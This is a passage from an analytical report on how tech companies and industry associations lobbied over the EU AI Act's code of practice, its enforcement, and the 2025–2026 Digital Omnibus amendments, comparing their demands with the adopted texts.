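The Observatory concluded that the companies "got their way". The sequence of events supports that conclusion, and the identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common text. But the drafters also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate.

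Critics replied that the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the new test would exclude any rights risk that did not come from a model's superior capabilities, however serious the harm. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), eight current and former MEPs told Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code to narrow what the legislators had agreed.

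The final text of July 2025 gave the critics some of what they wanted. Discrimination is still not among the four risks that every provider must assess. However, providers must also draw up their own list of possible systemic risks, and they must consider risks to fundamental rights when they do, with non-discrimination given as an example. The provider still decides whether such a risk is systemic. In its April 2025 paper *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft had asked for harmful manipulation to become optional too, but this request failed.

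### Copyright checks on training data

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. A website can opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated crawlers should avoid. Authors' groups object that nobody asked their members for permission. They point out that an author cannot check whether a company respected an opt-out without knowing what the company trained on. Nina George of the European Writers' Council wanted a title-by-title list of the works used.

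Opt-outs do little to protect authors when a developer gets its data from someone else. If whoever compiled the dataset copied pirated books, the developer may never visit a website where the author could have objected. The second draft of the code therefore called for "copyright due diligence" on third-party datasets.

Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, sent to the German economics ministry in February 2025, called for deleting two copyright measures that it said would reverse the burden of proof. These were apparently the checks on datasets and a duty to ensure lawful access. Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, written for the German finance ministry, asked for due diligence to be subject to "reasonable efforts". Some limit was sensible, because developers cannot trace the rights to every document in a large dataset. But they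 can at least ask the supplier where the data came from, which an individual author cannot do.

The third draft replaced due diligence on third-party datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. Google had used that phrase, though it is also common in legal texts. The final text has no measure on third-party datasets, so the companies got more on this point than Google had asked for.

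Rights holders did better on other points. Signatories must not bypass paywalls when crawling the web, and must exclude sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent infringers. They must respect robots.txt and other widely used opt-outs. They must also take technical measures to stop their models from reproducing protected works unlawfully, where the third draft had required only reasonable efforts. CCIA Europe complained that the copyright section had "worsened", citing complaint handling, requirements for search engines and vague plans for new opt-out methods. However, the third draft already had a complaints procedure.

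### Outside evaluation and other safety duties

The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk and adds detail to their duties under the Act. They must set out in advance how they will assess risks and which risks they will not accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must also decide who in the company oversees risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it independently. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities.

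Outside evaluation was one of the industry's main objections. Google warned that compulsory third-party assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. Microsoft argued that the Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing, and that qualified assessors were scarce.

The final code still requires independent outside evaluators. It makes exceptions if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the provider has searched properly and found nobody qualified. CCIA Europe called the safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", citing the outside evaluations as an example. The companies were right that the requirement goes further than the Act, but a provider that dislikes it can try to show compliance in another way.

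BSA was less critical than some other associations. It welcomed the additional flexibility and better protection of trade secrets, according to a report reproduced by BSA (2025).

### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must comply with the rules on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta and Apple are not on the list.

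Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* says the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early drafts. Google still worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

Meta had attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. In February 2025, five months before the final text was available, its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign the code (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). He confirmed the refusal in July, saying that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act itself.

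The AI Pact, an earlier voluntary scheme, was much less demanding than the code. More than 100 companies joined when the Commission launched its pledges in September 2024. They promised to adopt an AI governance strategy, work out which of their systems were likely to be high-risk, and train their staff. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed at the launch. Apple, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral did not, though Anthropic and Mistral later signed the code. Unlike the pact, the code helps a company prove that it is complying with the law.

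### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce the rules on models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

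On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. That month three organisations, two MEPs and several researchers urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, fines and market bans where necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify the computing power and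 test results that providers report, because the strictest duties rely on the companies' own declarations.

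## The campaign to delay and loosen the Act, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, the month the AI Act entered into force, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Daniel Ek of Spotify published an article in The Economist urging Europe to embrace open-source AI. They complained of overlapping rules that authorities applied inconsistently, and warned that regulating theoretical harms in advance would stifle new technology. Their main example was that data protection regulators had told Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts.

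Until then, companies had mostly fought over the Act's wording. Over the following year they asked the EU to simplify its digital laws as a whole, and then to postpone the parts of the Act that did not yet apply.

### Withheld products

Meta and Apple held back AI products from Europe in the summer of 2024, but neither blamed the AI Act. Meta paused the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, after Ireland's data protection authority objected to its training plans under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A month later it said the EU would not get its next Llama models, which handle images as well as text. It cited an unpredictable regulatory environment, and the dispute was again about the GDPR.

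Apple delayed Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to work with competitors' products. Apple said this requirement could force it to compromise users' privacy and security.

Meta AI and Apple Intelligence both reached the EU in the spring of 2025. The delays show that EU digital law can hold up users' access to a product by some months, but they are weak evidence of the AI Act's effects, because most of the Act did not yet apply. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of each delay was legally necessary and how much was meant to pressure regulators.

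### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. A claimant normally has to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the company's software. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused the harm.

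On 28 January 2025, AmCham EU and other industry associations called on the Commission to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. They argued in AmCham EU's *Joint statement* (2025) that the revised Product Liability Directive already covered AI, and that a second, overlapping law would add complexity and hinder innovation. Two weeks later the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

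The two laws overlapped less than AmCham EU suggested. The Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a CV-screening tool therefore cannot sue under that directive, whereas the withdrawn one could have helped with such a claim.

The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but several governments already doubted the need for the proposal, and the member drafting an opinion for Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the directive, opposed the withdrawal.

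### "Stop the clock"

In July 2025 AmCham EU published its priorities for the Commission's coming digital simplification package. AmCham EU's *Tidying up tech* (2025) says that they covered cybersecurity, data, connectivity and AI, and that 84 per cent of its members named regulation as a primary obstacle to growth and investment. The figure does not measure how much investment the rules have prevented.

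The best-known call for delay came from European companies. On 3 July, the date of AmCham EU's paper, more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral AI, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. General Catalyst, a US venture capital firm, led the initiative behind the letter. CCIA Europe had called for a pause the week before the letter appeared.

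A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. On 9 July, 43 associations, including European Digital Rights and the consumer organisation BEUC, urged the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, as reported in Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. In September, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, also called for a pause in the high-risk rules. His 2024 report on competitiveness had strongly influenced the Commission's programme.

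### Standards that did not yet exist

The industry's best argument was that companies could not reasonably prepare for the high-risk rules without harmonised standards. A standard would specify, for example, how to measure a system's accuracy and what to document. Without one, a company has to guess what regulators will accept, and may have to redo the work when the standard appears.

The European AI Forum, which represents AI start-ups, warned in October 2025 that the standards were unlikely to be ready in time (EAIF, 2025). A paper in Germany's lobby register, *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, asked for a delay of at least 24 months because key standards would probably not be finished before December 2026.

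Companies could comply without standards, which are voluntary, but doing so would have been hardest for small companies with few lawyers, and makers of some biometric systems would have needed an outside assessment. The argument therefore justified postponing the high-risk rules, but not permanently weakening them or pausing the rules for general-purpose models, which had their own code of practice from July 2025.

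The Commission ordered the standards in May 2023, a year before the Act's adoption, and set a deadline of April 2025. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, did the work. Experts sent by national standards bodies had to reach consensus on about ten subjects while the law was still changing. They could not simply copy international standards, which mostly address risks to an organisation, because the Act protects the people an AI system affects. The first draft did not go out for public comment until October 2025.

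In a January 2025 study, Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the 143 standards committee members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google. Engineers from these companies know the technology, but they also help define what their employers must do. National standards bodies vote on the final text, however, and the study does not show that the companies slowed the committee's work.

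### Pressure from Washington

US Vice-President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He criticised two EU laws by name, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

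Ten days later President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules targeted American companies. He repeated the threat in August. The US Mission's April letter about the code of practice was aimed more directly at the AI Act.

American pressure made it harder to keep the rules as they were, but the Commission's turn towards deregulation began earlier. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised in late 2024 to reduce the burden on business (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). The Commission adopted the work programme containing the withdrawal of the liability directive on the same day as Vance's speech, so the withdrawal was not a response to it.

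### The Commission's proposal and "Article by article"

The European Commission published its proposed amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on 19 November 2025. The high-risk rules would apply some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than fixed final dates. Providers would no longer have to register a system on the Act's high-risk list if they judged that it was not high-risk. A separate proposal would amend the GDPR and other data laws. AmCham EU called the wider Digital Omnibus a strong first step.

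In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the two proposals with the industry's lobby papers in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*, which sets quotations from the papers beside the proposed legal text. Many of the quotations come from replies to the Commission's consultation, and others come from Germany's lobby register and letters to governments. *Article by article* does not quote AmCham EU.

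The comparison finds three matches on the AI Act:

- **Registration.** DOT Europe wanted to exempt providers that could justify treating a system as not high-risk. The Commission proposed this exemption. DigitalEurope had wanted to abolish compulsory registration altogether.
- **Delay.** CCIA and DigitalEurope wanted at least 12 months between the publication of standards and the start of the high-risk rules. Meta wanted to pause the Act's implementation and enforcement first and reform it afterwards.
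- **Sensitive data.** The Act let providers of high-risk systems use data on matters such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. Google and ITI wanted to extend this permission to all AI systems and general-purpose models, and the Commission proposed to do so.

The third change has a practical justification, because a company can hardly test whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. The two campaign groups reply that technical corrections often fail to remove bias and give companies a reason to collect more sensitive data. The adopted law kept the extension but allows this use of sensitive data only where it is "strictly necessary".

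Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl conclude that the campaign by Big Tech and the Trump administration "clearly paid off". The close matches on registration and sensitive data show that the Commission gave the companies much of what they wanted. But a search for matches does not show how many demands failed, or who else asked for the same changes. The two groups themselves think that insurers' lobbying was probably decisive for one of the GDPR changes, on automated decisions.

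The Business and Human Rights Centre asked eight companies and associations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, CCIA and DigitalEurope, to respond to the January analysis. It lists no response from Google, Meta or Microsoft. Apple, TikTok, DigitalEurope and six others rejected claims by the Observatory, but the Centre reports those rejections in connection with a February study of lobbying against the planned Digital Fairness Act. Where an organisation commented on both publications, the Centre published a single reply, so DigitalEurope's may also address the January analysis. CCIA declined to comment on the February study.

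### The April 2026 demands and the adopted law

European industry kept up its own campaign while Parliament and the Council worked on the proposal. In March 2026, DigitalEurope and 44 other associations issued the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which called for fewer regulatory burdens. They cited an estimate that complying with EU regulation in general, not just the AI Act, costs businesses about €500 billion a year.

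AmCham EU and 14 other associations, including CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, ITI and the European carmakers' association, made more specific demands on 10 April in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). By then, Parliament and Council had adopted their positions and were negotiating the final text. The table compares the main demands with the law as adopted, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

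| Demand, April 2026 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Adopted law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadlines for high-risk systems | Start depends on standards, with final dates as a backstop | 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Met |
| 12 months' grace for marking AI-generated content, for new systems too | Six months, existing systems only | Four months, existing systems only | Not met |
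| The same grace period for disclosing deepfakes and certain AI-written texts | None | None | Not met |
| No registration for listed systems that the provider judges not high-risk | No registration | Registration stays, with a shorter form | Not met, apart from the shorter form |
| Less overlap with product laws, by moving all those in one group out of the Act's direct reach | No such move | Only machinery moves; the Commission can limit duplicate duties for other products | Partly met |

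The fixed deadlines can hardly be credited to the April statement, since Parliament and Council already agreed on them. In its January paper, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the finance industry association AFME had asked for a fixed delay to December 2027. Ireland also preferred fixed dates, according to governments' comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates make planning easier, but companies will have to comply even if the standards are late again.

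The delay is 16 months for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 12 months for AI in regulated products. Its effect will last much longer for some systems, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. New units of the same model are exempt too, so a hiring tool first sold in 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

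The associations got a shorter delay to the marking rules than the Commission had proposed. These rules require providers to make AI-generated images, sound, video and text detectable by machines. The Commission had proposed a deadline of 2 February 2027 for systems already on the market before August 2026, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, but the adopted deadline was 2 December 2026.

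The registration requirement also remained, but providers no longer have to summarise their reasons in the public database. They must still document their assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it. Outsiders can find out that a company has exempted a system, but it will be harder for them to judge whether the exemption was justified.

The overlap with product laws caused the most trouble in the talks. Makers of products that use AI, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, have to follow both the AI Act and the safety law for their product. Parliament, supported by the associations, wanted to leave AI in these products mainly to the safety laws. The talks broke down over this question in late April (Köver, 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*).

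The compromise of 7 May moved only machinery to its own product law, and the Commission must write matching AI requirements into that law by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can lift particular duties under the Act where the product law protects people equally well. BEUC feared this power would become a back door for further deregulation. Naranjo (2026), in *The AI Omnibus*, attributes the machinery change to German industry, which has a more obvious interest in it than Big Tech.

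Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. The Council followed on 29 June, and the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original high-risk deadline. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Naranjo, of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, objected that the EU had weakened safeguards before they could take effect and without an impact assessment.

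### New duties and a new ban

The amendments also added rules, most prominently a ban on "nudifier" tools, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools built for these purposes, and general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

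According to Köver, the ban on nudification apps became a priority after users of the chatbot Grok created millions of non-consensual deepfakes within days in early 2026. Although the ban went against the general push for fewer rules, AmCham EU and the other signatories of the April statement supported it in principle. It has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

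Another addition applies when someone turns a company's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, and authorities can now fine it if it doesn't. It can still avoid these duties by clearly stating that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, a statement much like the disclaimers Mozilla had opposed.

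The AI Office also gained sole oversight of many systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying model. Large companies may prefer one regulator to 27, although the AI Office can inspect their premises and fine them.

### AmCham EU's agenda to 2029

*Attractiveness of Europe*, AmCham EU's agenda for 2024 to 2029, suggests that the association will keep asking for simpler rules. It accepts that regulation can encourage fairness and innovation, but argues that companies and public authorities are struggling with the volume and speed of new rules. Its digital section favours a more unified single market and a framework that encourages innovation.

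AmCham EU is now campaigning over the Cloud and AI Development Act, a planned EU law meant partly to reduce dependence on foreign technology. In October 2026 it objected that several parts of the plan would restrict providers because of their origin, even where origin had no clear link to a security risk. It warned of less competition, higher costs and slower adoption of AI, and asked for criteria based on risk instead of ownership or nationality. Members of its Digital Economy Committee discussed the plan with MEPs in Strasbourg on 24 and 25 November, along with the Digital Omnibus and the EU's cybersecurity law.

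AmCham EU's members have a more distinctly American interest here than in the debate on the AI Act, because limits based on origin would favour their European competitors, while the Act's duties apply to European and US companies alike. AmCham EU has a point that a European owner does not make a service secure. But a provider's origin can create risk, because US authorities can order American cloud companies to hand over data even if it is stored in Europe.
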